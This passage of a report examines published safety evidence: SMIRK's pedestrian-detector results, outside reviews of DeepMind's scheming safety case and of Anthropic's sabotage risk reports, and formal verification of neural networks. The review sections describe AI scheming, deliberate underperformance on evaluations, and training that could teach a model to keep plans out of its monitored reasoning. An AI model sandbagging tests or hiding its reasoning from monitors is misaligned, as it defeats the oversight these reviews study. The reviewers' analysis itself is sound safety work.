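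The developers examined the images of the child, which they called "the most troublesome slice of data", and showed that the limits still held for them. Nearly all of the child's misses occur beyond 80 metres, where the component misses the child in about one image in four and no numerical limit applies. At close range, the results for the construction worker are about ten times worse than those for the child. The construction worker also has the lowest average precision, the paper's summary measure, of the three pedestrians. With the anomaly detector, the scores are 0.974 for the construction worker, 0.987 for the child and 0.995 for the business woman.

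The construction worker's clothes are the most likely explanation. Nobody wears work clothes in the development data or the internal test data, and on the internal test data the anomaly detector rejected only 21 of about 135,000 correct detections. Partial views cannot explain the difference, because at most 226 of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres involve somebody at the edge of the image. But with only one construction worker, nobody can separate the effect of his clothes from that of his build or the way he moves.

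Misses of the construction worker also tend to come in runs. If they were scattered at random among his images within 50 metres, only a little over 1% of all five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, about half the actual share. The limit on repeated misses is meant to catch such runs, so the rejections of this worker probably also explain most of the 2.3%.

In the driving tests, SMIRK braked for the construction worker every time. He appears in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, or eight drives counting repeats. If SMIRK had an 8.4% chance of missing him in the first image of each drive, it would still detect him in that image in all eight drives about half the time. Eight drives are therefore too few to show that the problem is harmless.

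A researcher with access to the images AI Sweden holds could settle the matter by counting the misses for the construction worker. This would not require the simulator, because the software in Socha and colleagues' repository includes a command for training and evaluating the anomaly detector.

### Figures copied from the wrong row

The same kind of subtraction reveals an error in the main table of verification results. Within 50 metres, the pedestrian detector alone finds 86,847 pedestrians and misses 165, for a total of 87,012. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK finds 84,085 of them, so it must miss 2,927. The main table has 2,972, but the table that compares the results with the requirements has the correct figure.

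The wrong number probably comes from copying part of one row into the other, rather than from swapping two digits. The correct number of misses within 80 metres is 2,972, and the 98.05% recall in the 50-metre row is also the value that the counts give for 80 metres. The correct recall within 50 metres is 96.6%, which matches the paper's separate results for nearby pedestrians. Anyone who relies only on the published 98.05% would undercount the missed pedestrians by more than a third, but the error does not affect the comparison with the requirements.

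Other percentages are hard to compare because the developers divided by different totals. They report that SMIRK finds 94.4% of all pedestrians within 80 metres and 99.4% of children. The 99.4% is a share of the images that contain a child, but the 94.4% is a share of all images, including those with nobody in them, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. This exaggerates how much easier children are to detect than the average pedestrian. As a share of the images that contain a pedestrian, the overall figure would be 98.0%.

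### What the false-positive rate leaves out

The limit on false positives also depends on an average. The groups for men, women and children contain 207,884 of the 208,884 verification images. The remaining 1,000 must show the cube and the pyramid, since these two shapes have 20 scenarios each and 25 images per scenario would make 1,000. The same subtraction leaves 1,000 images of the sphere and the cone in the internal test data.

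On the verification data, the pedestrian detector alone produced 990 false positives, 534 from images in the three pedestrian groups and 456 from the shapes. The detector draws at most one box per image, so it mistook a shape for a person in 456 out of 1,000 images. On the internal test data, it did so in 688 out of 1,000. Borg and colleagues report that the anomaly detector then rejected all these shapes in both datasets.

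The pedestrian detector therefore does badly on its own against plain geometric shapes. Its published rate of 0.21% false positives per image doesn't reflect this, because fewer than one image in 200 shows a shape. If the developers had generated ten times as many images of shapes, the same detector's rate would have been about nine times higher. A limit on false positives per image means little unless the requirement also specifies what share of the images show something that could cause one.

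SMIRK relies almost entirely on its anomaly detector to avoid braking for such shapes, but it does not use the detector within 10 metres. The scripts that generated the images placed every shape at least 10 metres away, so the image tests provide no evidence about shorter distances.

The developers' explanation of the false positives also seems to describe a different set of images. They attribute the 330 false positives within 80 metres about equally to pyramids and children. But their detailed results include only five false positives from children at that range, and shapes must account for more than 90% of the 330. The explanation fits the 990 false positives at all distances, of which 456 came from shapes and 512 from children.

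The anomaly detector performed very differently on the two datasets. Within 80 metres, it removed 431 false positives and 20 correct detections from the internal test results, but 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections from the verification results. The developers could not have seen this problem in the internal test, which included nobody in work clothes. It appears in the published counts because they reserved different human figures for verification.

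### Two collisions that count as passes

SMIRK passed two driving tests in which the car hit the pedestrian. In the first, TC-OS-5, a woman starts 20 metres ahead and runs towards the car, which is travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h). The car hits her at 15.99 metres per second. According to Borg and colleagues, "SMIRK brakes but barely reduces the speed".

Immediate braking should have made a large difference. Suppose the car slows by 8 metres per second every second, roughly what a car with good tyres can do on dry asphalt, and the woman keeps running at 3 metres per second, the speed the developers list for a fast pedestrian. After t seconds, the car has covered 16t − 4t² metres and the woman 3t. They meet when these distances add up to 20 metres, after about 1.6 seconds. By then the car has slowed to about 3.4 metres per second (12 km/h).

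The gap remains under less favourable assumptions. The car would hit her at about 11 metres per second if braking began half a second late, or if it began at once but at half strength. Braking at full strength would slow the car by 0.01 metres per second in about a thousandth of a second, yet the car would have needed just over a second to reach her even without braking, so in effect it did not brake.

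The published results do not show why. The developers report no delay between the radar's first warning and the start of braking, but they measure the delay from that warning, which comes when the radar first estimates the time to collision at under 4 seconds. Even if the radar took a second to detect the woman, the recorded delay would be zero. The simulated brakes might also have responded slowly, or the recorded speed might be wrong. The developers measured the distance at the first warning in every scenario, but the paper gives only the difference between that distance and the distance at which braking started. The original measurements would show whether the radar was late, and they may be in the full test report in the repository.

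The same question applies to the second collision, TC-OS-9. The pedestrian starts 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 metres per second, and the car hits her at 3.11 metres per second. If the car had braked immediately at the strength assumed above, it would have stopped in less than 8 metres. The result would fit a delay of about 0.6 seconds or braking at about half that strength.

The safety case covers only the learned component, so a late radar or weak brakes would fall outside it. The driving tests are meant to check the whole system, but neither fault would make a test fail. The tests would catch both if they set a maximum speed at impact, based on what prompt braking could achieve.

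The table of results also does not match the list of scenarios. In at least 13 of the 25 scenarios, the car's initial speed falls outside the range given in the list. In TC-OS-6, for instance, the car should start at 15 to 20 metres per second, but the results give 3.73. In TC-OS-11 and TC-OS-17, the pedestrian should start less than 25 metres ahead of the car, but the results give minimum distances between the two of 33 and 32 metres respectively.

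In TC-OS-24, the car travels at 4.81 metres per second and the pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second. The time to collision could not have fallen below 4 seconds until they were about 23 metres apart, but they never came closer than 30 metres. Either SMIRK braked too early or one of the published values is wrong. The published results therefore do not establish that the drives covered the planned combinations. The executable scenarios in the repository should show which values the developers used.

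### Reuse of SMIRK, and the limits of arithmetic

No one seems to have published an independent reanalysis of SMIRK's results. There is also little sign of reuse. A software catalogue listed 16 users who had bookmarked Socha and colleagues' repository and only two recorded events in the preceding year. The repository's front page names three related research projects besides the one that produced SMIRK, but reports no findings from them. Researchers may have used copies of the repository without publishing anything, so these figures are weak evidence for or against reuse.

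Borg and colleagues planned to use search algorithms to look for driving scenarios in which SMIRK fails. These algorithms run many simulations and use the results of each to choose more dangerous conditions for the next. Scenarios with construction workers within 50 metres would be a good place to start. Unlike the recalculations, a search could find failures in situations the developers never tested.

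Recalculation can only use the categories in which the developers counted their results. Readers can calculate the construction worker's miss rate because he was the only man in the verification data. If the data had also included a man in business clothes whom SMIRK almost never missed, the miss rate for men would have been about 4%, and readers could not have separated the two men's results by subtraction. The counts also don't cover a person lying in the road or a deer crossing it, because the developers put neither in the images. A reader has to know about roads and the people who use them to notice that such cases are missing.

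## What outside reviewers find in published safety arguments

Expert reviewers can look for omissions in a safety case that recalculating its results would not reveal. Their conclusions are judgements, so a reader has to consider who the reviewers were, what they could see and whether anyone else can check their reasoning. The most detailed recent reviews concern large language models, whose developers have begun to publish safety cases and similar risk reports.

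### How a reviewer attacks a safety case

Reviewers call a reason to doubt a safety argument a defeater. Some defeaters show that a claim is false. For example, if SMIRK failed to brake for someone standing in its lane, that would refute the claim that it brakes whenever a collision is imminent. Other defeaters only weaken the evidence for a claim. SMIRK's verification images show just three people, so good results on those images are limited evidence that the detector would recognise other people.

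*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for finding defeaters and applies it to a published safety case. Reviewers first establish which decision the safety case supports, what it covers and how long it should hold. They work out how the system could cause harm before they study the developer's analysis, so that the developer's list does not limit theirs. They then go through the argument claim by claim, concentrating on the claims whose failure would undermine the conclusion.

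For each important claim, outside reviewers ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model that lacks a dangerous ability fails a certain test 95% of the time. A model that has the ability might still fail 60% of the time, because the test is too narrow or because the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds by about 157. If the eleven tests overlapped so much that they provided only as much evidence as three independent ones, the factor would be about 4.

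Those numbers are invented. Barrett and colleagues published verbal ratings, ranging from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they considered numerical estimates too subjective and because the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did this part found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the ratings themselves were of little direct use.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

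Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It cited five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

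Six people reviewed the safety case, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. The team came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. It had experience in system safety, machine learning, AI evaluation and governance, but some members had never worked on a safety case. They used DeepMind's paper, its general safety framework and the model's public documentation, and had no access to internal records. DeepMind clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers report no reply to their findings.

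The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind only meant to demonstrate a method. They still found it unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, and they praised DeepMind for releasing the tests.

The scope was also unclear. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but gave no measurable condition under which it would lapse.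 This matters because the safety case relies on the model lacking situational awareness and good planning, which also make a model more useful, so a developer may add them while improving its product.

The reviewers' most damaging objection concerns DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind needed this claim to argue that a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so. Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing oversight of AI with oversight of employees.

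The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which people at a company caused damage without needing stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

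The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they are only indirect evidence about how well oversight stops someone who means to cause damage. They do count against the wording of DeepMind's top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", because that claim isn't limited to scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

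Barrett and colleagues found that nine of DeepMind's eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, so they counted about three distinct tests. Most of the tests examined the model by itself in a single session. In real use, a model may have tools, a memory and written instructions, which can give it information it would otherwise have to work out. The reviewers' own description of such a system had eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered one of them. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

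According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute criticised scheming evaluations more generally for anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations. That criticism applies most directly to studies presented as evidence that models do scheme. DeepMind used a model's failure on such tests as evidence that it cannot scheme, but a poorly controlled test can be misleading in that case too.

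Barrett and colleagues also argued that testing a model purely from the outside could never be enough for a system capable of severe harm. They noted that assurance for such systems typically requires failure probabilities of about one in a billion. By a standard statistical rule, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence only that the probability of failure is below about 3/n. Demonstrating one in a billion would therefore take about three billion failure-free trials, all representative of real use.

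The review lists 20 defeaters, and its notes credit DeepMind with already identifying ten of them. DeepMind knew, for example, that an AI might act too fast for human overseers and that DeepMind's tests might not reflect real sabotage. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. The outside reviewers found new problems and also insisted that the known ones needed an answer.

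Because the review is public, readers can find its mistakes too. One appendix gives $400 billion as the revenue of Google's cloud business, while another gives that figure for the whole company. The reviewers also call two of the stealth tests weak support for DeepMind's claim in one place and weak evidence against it in another. Neither mistake affects their main objections.

### The engineering records they asked for

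The reviewers asked for six records that developers in established safety-critical industries would normally produce. If DeepMind had these records, the reviewers had not seen them.

| Record requested | What the reviewers found in DeepMind's paper |
|---|---|
| System definition | The tested models, but no boundary for the system in use |
| Hazard log | Three threats described in prose, without severity ratings or an argument that the list was complete |
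| Risk-reduction targets | None |
| Criticality classification | None |
| Verification and validation plan | Detailed tests, but no links to safety requirements or required levels of confidence |
| Residual risk assessment | A list of doubts, but no estimate of the risk they leave |

A criticality classification combines how severe a harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. The reviewers made their own assessment and concluded that the system needed the most rigorous kind of assurance. They also wanted full test designs, representative logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the oversight described in the argument was in place.

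SMIRK's developers published several of these items, including a system description, a hazard analysis and tests tied to requirements, but they too set no target based on a tolerable number of deaths or injuries. This omission matters less for a simulated car than for a model in use at one of the world's largest companies.

### What reviewers learn from confidential access

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had much more access to the developer Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, an internal review, and sample data. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then asked for details about some of the answers.

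METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to leave unwanted plans out of its written reasoning, where monitors would look for them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders with only the public report could hardly have discovered this, because they could not question Anthropic about its training records.

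METR's published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it could not directly verify some of Anthropic's estimates and interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

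In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a similar overall verdict on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but considered several supporting claims weak. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally given more positive answers and changed them after Anthropic followed up, which METR thought might have pressured them. The original answers were in another public Anthropic document, so any careful reader could have raised this objection.

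METR learned only from confidential correspondence that one of Anthropic's published experiments had methodological problems. The model had probably performed worse at the potentially dangerous task being tested than the published results indicated. This slightly reassured METR about the task but made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

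Reviewers given confidential access can still reach an unfavourable verdict. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, METR questioned the survey evidence and objected that the argument overlooked a substantial speed-up of AI research before it is fully automated.

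### How far a better structure would help

Some defects in these arguments might be easier to spot if developers used a common format. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes templates that break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. It classifies claims by whether they assert a property, set a constraint or describe a capability, and it distinguishes seven families of evidence, including experiments, expert judgement, formal methods and records from use. In this scheme, DeepMind's case would rest mainly on a capability claim supported by experiments, and a reviewer could see at once that the case contained no records from use.

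Lee and colleagues designed their templates for systems that change after approval. For example, an organisation may build a product on another company's language model, and that company may update the model without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update the safety case automatically as new test results arrive. This might have helped with DeepMind's safety case, which was vague about how long it would remain valid.

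A template can't supply missing evidence, though. DeepMind had already diagrammed its argument, with a box for the evidence about human oversight. The reviewers had to read the text behind the box to find that this evidence was little more than an analogy.

Publication allows others to build on an argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case that starts from DeepMind's and includes a table of defeaters, some marked as still open. The new case relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards, whereas DeepMind's relied on the model's inability. According to the paper, many defeaters that would be fatal to an inability argument therefore matter less. This suggests that a published argument can develop through criticism, but whether the new version is sounder depends on how well the safeguards work.

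### Three kinds of access

The arrangement for access determines who can check a reviewer's findings.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can repeat the check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public release | SMIRK, apart from its restricted images | Anyone with the skills and the necessary software | Anything the developers did not record or release |
| Confidential access | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Reviewers whom the developer admits | Redacted passages, private answers and sometimes parts of the review |
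| Regulatory file | Technical documentation under the EU AI Act | Authorities and, for some systems, an approved assessment body | Most of the file, from everyone else |

DeepMind's case falls between the first two rows because the argument and tests are public but any internal engineering records are not. Anyone can repeat the review's reasoning from the same documents. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers disclose the existence of material that must stay confidential, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

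METR followed a similar approach with Anthropic's 2026 report. It told readers there were five redactions, assessed the reason given for each and reported that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, a power METR wants to remove from future agreements. When a developer has this power, readers who see only favourable reviews cannot know whether it blocked others.

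Access to a company's own systems can come with stricter terms. In mid-2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The company told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that, in a separate review of Anthropic's rate of progress, redactions limited how detailed METR's estimates could be.

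Outside reviews also depend on someone requesting them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi noted that a trust with the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's August report had not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% on one measure because it did not commit the company to an outside search for new kinds of risk before deployment.

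Regulators can demand documents that developers would rather withhold. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market and give it to the authorities on a reasoned request. The authorities must protect trade secrets, so outsiders generally cannot see the file or judge how carefully an official read it. Lee and colleagues propose a registry that would let oversight bodies compare safety cases from different developers, but it would not by itself make those cases public.

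The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Cars are largely outside these duties because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

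### Confirmation bias and the case for publication

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues adopted the suggestion in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe.

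In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave also criticised the project's independent adviser. An independent adviser is therefore not enough if its staff share the same assumption or do not examine the safety case closely.

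Defenders of open safety cases can reply that publication exposes an argument to people with no stake in its success, and there is some evidence for this. Peer review missed the discrepancy between SMIRK's 1% limit and the 3% its developers tested, but anyone can find it. The DeepMind review lists ten defeaters beyond those it credits to DeepMind. But publication doesn't guarantee such scrutiny. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that none of the work it cites on safety cases for AI alignment (whether a system pursues the aims its developers intend) had undergone formal peer review. SMIRK also seems to have had no published independent reanalysis.

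Anthropic's mistake about training pressure was found through confidential questions, so outside review can be useful even without publication. Outside reviewers may also have their own interests. Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, the method his team used to judge DeepMind's argument, and some of the reported defects are departures from the guidance associated with it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News, but developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has closer ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group.

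None of these reviews included a comparison group. A team that sets out to break a safety case will probably find faults in a sound one too, so a long list of defeaters does not show that outsiders judge better than insiders. Researchers could run a fairer test by planting known errors in some safety cases, leaving others intact, and giving them all to both developers and outsiders. The researchers could then compare how many real errors each group found and how many false alarms it raised.

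An easier check could use material that already exists. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case each wrote down their doubts before discussing them. If they published those lists, others could use the overlap to estimate how many problems all six had missed, as SMIRK's developers did in their inspections. The estimate would be too low if all six tended to overlook the same kinds of problems, because those problems would not affect the overlap.

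## Formal verification of released neural networks

Tests can cover only some of the situations a system could meet. When a network's trained weights are public, researchers can sometimes prove that its output stays within safe limits for every input in a stated range. This is called formal verification, and it gives a more certain answer than testing, though usually to a narrower question.

### What a proof establishes

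A proof about a network shows that for every input in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. For a collision-avoidance network, X might be every situation in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and Y every output that advises a turn. A test, by contrast, checks only one member of X. The proof applies only to the exact weights examined, not to a retrained copy.

Researchers have to define both sets mathematically, which is easy for distances and speeds but hard for pictures. Nobody can write down the set of all camera images that show a construction worker, so nobody can prove that SMIRK detects every construction worker. For image networks, researchers usually prove weaker properties, for example that the network gives the same answer for one photograph when each pixel changes by no more than a small amount.

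A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how a proof works. This example is adapted from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), with one sign changed. Each hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. For an input x, the first neuron computes h₁ = max(0, x) and the second computes h₂ = max(0, −x). The output is y = h₁ + h₂, which equals the absolute value of x.

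Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that y lies between 0 and 2. It therefore cannot prove the property, although the property is true. The upper bound of 2 comes from adding the largest values of the two neurons, which never occur together, since h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1 and h₂ only when x is −1.

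Splitting the problem into two cases removes the difficulty. If x is zero or more, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, then h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Once a case fixes each neuron as on or off, checking it takes only linear arithmetic. But the number of cases can double with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons could require checking about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Their proof turns logic puzzles known to be hard into ReLU networks, so a fast method for all networks would also solve all those puzzles quickly.

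Verification tools therefore try to avoid splitting. One way is to bound each neuron's output above and below with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, so in the example h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, without splitting. The lines give a tighter bound than plain ranges because they reflect both neurons' dependence on the same x. In deeper networks the line bounds are usually not exact, so the best current tools compute them first and split only where they are too loose.

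A tool can show that a property is false by finding a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. For the claim that y never exceeds 0.9, x = 0.95 is a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but checking a claimed proof is much harder.

### ACAS Xu and the first large proofs

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its development focused on a table that lists the best advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table is over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it in under 3 megabytes.

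Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. A network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters, while SMIRK's pedestrian detector has more than 500 times as many parameters.

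Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because they accept a continuous range of inputs and could give bad advice on inputs between the simulated ones. They built a tool called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property being verified. It keeps separate variables for each neuron's values before and after ReLU, which at first need not be consistent with each other. It then corrects the inconsistencies one by one. If it has to correct the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all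 the others. On eight simple trial problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each within 93 seconds, while the best of five existing solvers solved three.

| Property | Networks tested | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
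| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
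| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 for each | 1 for each | 0 | 0 |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's output was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

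The 35 violations of property 2, by contrast, led the researchers to reconsider the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable. They may well be right, but this was a judgement about what the aircraft ought to do, which no proof could supply. In the terms used for SMIRK, the researchers used Reluplex for verification, and the result led them to do some validation.

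Katz and colleagues also checked how far the inputs could change without changing the advice. For one of the five situations they examined, changes of up to 0.025 in any input never altered the advice, but some change of up to 0.05 did. They could do this only around individual points. Proving the same stability for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and they managed it only for small networks.

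These networks are an early research prototype, not the table-based system. The ten properties cover selected situations and do not establish that the networks agree with the table everywhere. The proofs also concern only the advice. Whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision depends on how accurate its sensors are, how promptly it turns and what the intruder does. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an existing analysis that had looked for starting positions from which no collision could occur under a table-based controller from the same family.

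### A competition on shared networks

Because the ACAS Xu networks were public, anyone with a new verification method could try it on the same problems. Since 2020, an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has extended this to many other networks. Participants submit tools, and the organisers run them on rented computers of equal cost, with networks and properties in standard file formats. The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 13 tools and 24 sets.

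The ACAS Xu set now contains 186 problems, because the organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks. In 2026 three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, finding that the property holds in 139 problems and fails in 47. Reluplex took about 2.7 hours on average for each of its 41 proofs of property 1. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since all three tools used graphics processors.

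Researchers are still learning how the released networks behave. Four tools found a counterexample to every one of the 50 problems in "monotonic ACAS Xu", a new set in 2026. Ladner and colleagues have not yet described the exact property, but the name suggests that it concerns whether a score moves consistently in one direction as an input rises.

Collins Aerospace also contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, and seven tools solved all 62 problems about them, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. Results for image networks are less encouraging. On three traffic-sign networks, the best tool found small pixel changes that altered the network's answer in 36 of 45 problems, and no tool proved any network safe against such changes. The object-detection set uses a version of YOLO that takes images only 52 pixels wide and replaces most of the original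 network with a much smaller one, so a proof about SMIRK's full detector would be a far bigger task.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verification tool may itself contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the table gives the results for seven of the 13 tools. Wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples.

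| Tool | Final place | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

The published totals of wrong answers do not separate invalid counterexamples from false proofs, which are more serious. An invalid counterexample wastes time, but anyone can detect it by running the network. A false proof may persuade somebody to rely on an unsafe network. Agate's developer attributed its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

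They probably also understate the number of false proofs. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds an input that refutes it.

The results for a set of vision transformers, a type of image network, illustrate the problem. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. It may have a better method for such networks, or some of its proofs may be false. The set's designers had removed most of the properties with known counterexamples, and warned that the set might therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, which is a reason for caution about this result.

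Some benchmark sets have answers known in advance. One converts logic puzzles with known solutions into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. Another contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed this second set, and the tool's only wrong answer in the main track was on it.

Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually back each claim that a property holds with a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would help most with tools whose code few people have read closely. Vibecheck, which came second, was written over two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It had no recorded wrong answers, but that record depends on what the other tools could refute.

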